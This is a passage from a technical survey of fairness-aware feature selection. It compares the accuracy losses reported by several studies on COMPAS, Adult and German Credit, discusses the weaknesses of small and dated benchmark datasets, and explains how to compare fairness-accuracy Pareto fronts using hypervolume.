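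| Survey of acceptable features (Grgić-Hlača and colleagues) | COMPAS | Accuracy, 68.1% to 63.0% | People who accept every feature, 12% to 95% |
| Removing proxies found from complaints (Galhotra and colleagues) | German Credit | Accuracy, 79% to 74% | Odds difference, 0.12 to 0.075 |

The table omits Khodadadian and colleagues because they never used their scores to select a subset of features, and Khadka and Paudel because they did not measure any gap between groups of people.

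Most of the losses look modest in total accuracy but are substantial as a share of the accuracy that the features add. On Adult, predicting a low income for everyone is already 76% accurate. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, ordinary training improved on that by about 9.6 points, and dropping the suspected proxies reduced the gain to 4.1 points. On COMPAS, a model with no features is about 56% accurate. SeqSel kept roughly three-fifths of the accuracy that the features could add to this baseline, and FairCFS kept only about a tenth.

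The rows are also hard to compare because they use different measures of performance and fairness. Even the three causal methods, which share a dataset and a measure, leave fairness gaps of different sizes. FairCFS lost more accuracy than SeqSel but also closed more of the gap. With only one result for each method, we cannot tell whether SeqSel would have lost as much accuracy if it had closed as much of the gap.

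### Weaknesses of the test data

Modest differences in accuracy are unreliable on small datasets. If two classifiers disagree about 15% of the borrowers in a test set of 300 German loans, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a four-point advantage could easily be luck. Averaging over several random splits reduces this error, but it cannot show how a method would perform on another population. Monjezi and colleagues found that the effects of feature selection could change considerably between closely related datasets.

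Random splits also mix older and newer records. Rodolfa and colleagues always tested their models on a later period than the training period, as a lender would have to. German Credit dates from the 1970s and Adult from 1994, so a new method that does well on them may fail on current applicants.

The standard datasets are especially limited as tests of feature selection because they have so few features. Duan and colleagues used a law school dataset with 11 features and an online course dataset with 10. The policy problems that Lamba and colleagues studied had between 220 and 3,465 features. With thousands of features, a method is more likely to find a harmless replacement for a proxy, but the remaining features are also more likely to reveal the group in combination. Results from datasets with about ten features cannot show which effect is larger.

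Errors in the recorded outcomes are a more serious problem because additional records do not correct them. COMPAS records arrests, and German Credit includes only people whose loans the bank approved. The accuracy loss from fairness in the table is too high if such records understate how often one group succeeds, and too low if they overstate it.

### Comparing whole Pareto fronts

Many of these difficulties would remain even with better data if researchers still published only one result per method. In Neutatz, Biessmann and Abedjan (2021), *Enforcing Constraints for Machine Learning Systems via Declarative Feature Selection*, different subsets of the COMPAS features gave very different combinations of F1 score and equal opportunity with each of three types of classifier. Which combination a method reaches depends partly on the stopping point its designers chose.

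Neutatz and colleagues tested 16 feature selection strategies on 19 datasets. They set requirements, such as a minimum F1 score and a maximum difference in true positive rates between groups, and counted how often each strategy found a subset of features that met them. Strategies that rank features by their value for prediction often failed when the fairness requirement was strict. Forward selection and NSGA-II, which test combinations of features, were better suited to those cases.

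Another approach is to compare the methods' entire fronts. Özbulak and colleagues judge a front by how close it comes to the best known results, how evenly it covers the range of trade-offs, and how many distinct options it offers. They tested this on medical images, but the calculations work for any classifier. A developer needs a suitable search method to produce a full front. Du, Zhao and colleagues warn in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) that combining fairness and accuracy with different weights can miss parts of the front, as the weighted score of Belitz and colleagues did in the earlier lending example.

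Du and colleagues summarise each front by its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area between the front and a reference point that is worse than every result. A larger area is better, but the choice of reference point can change which method scores higher. The lender's front in the earlier wrapper example had three subsets, with AUCs of 0.73, 0.74 and 0.77 and gaps of 2, 8 and 12 points. Another method might produce a single model with an AUC of 0.76 and a gap of 5 points. With a reference point at an AUC of 0.5 and a gap of 15 points, the three subsets have the larger area, 0.0315 against 0.0260. If the reference AUC is raised to 0.7, the single model has the larger area, 0.0060 against 0.0055.

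A lender that already knows the largest gap it will accept can avoid this problem by comparing the best AUC each method achieves within that limit. If the limit is five points, the single model is better than repayment history alone, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.73. If the limit is twelve points, the full set of features is better, with an AUC of 0.77.
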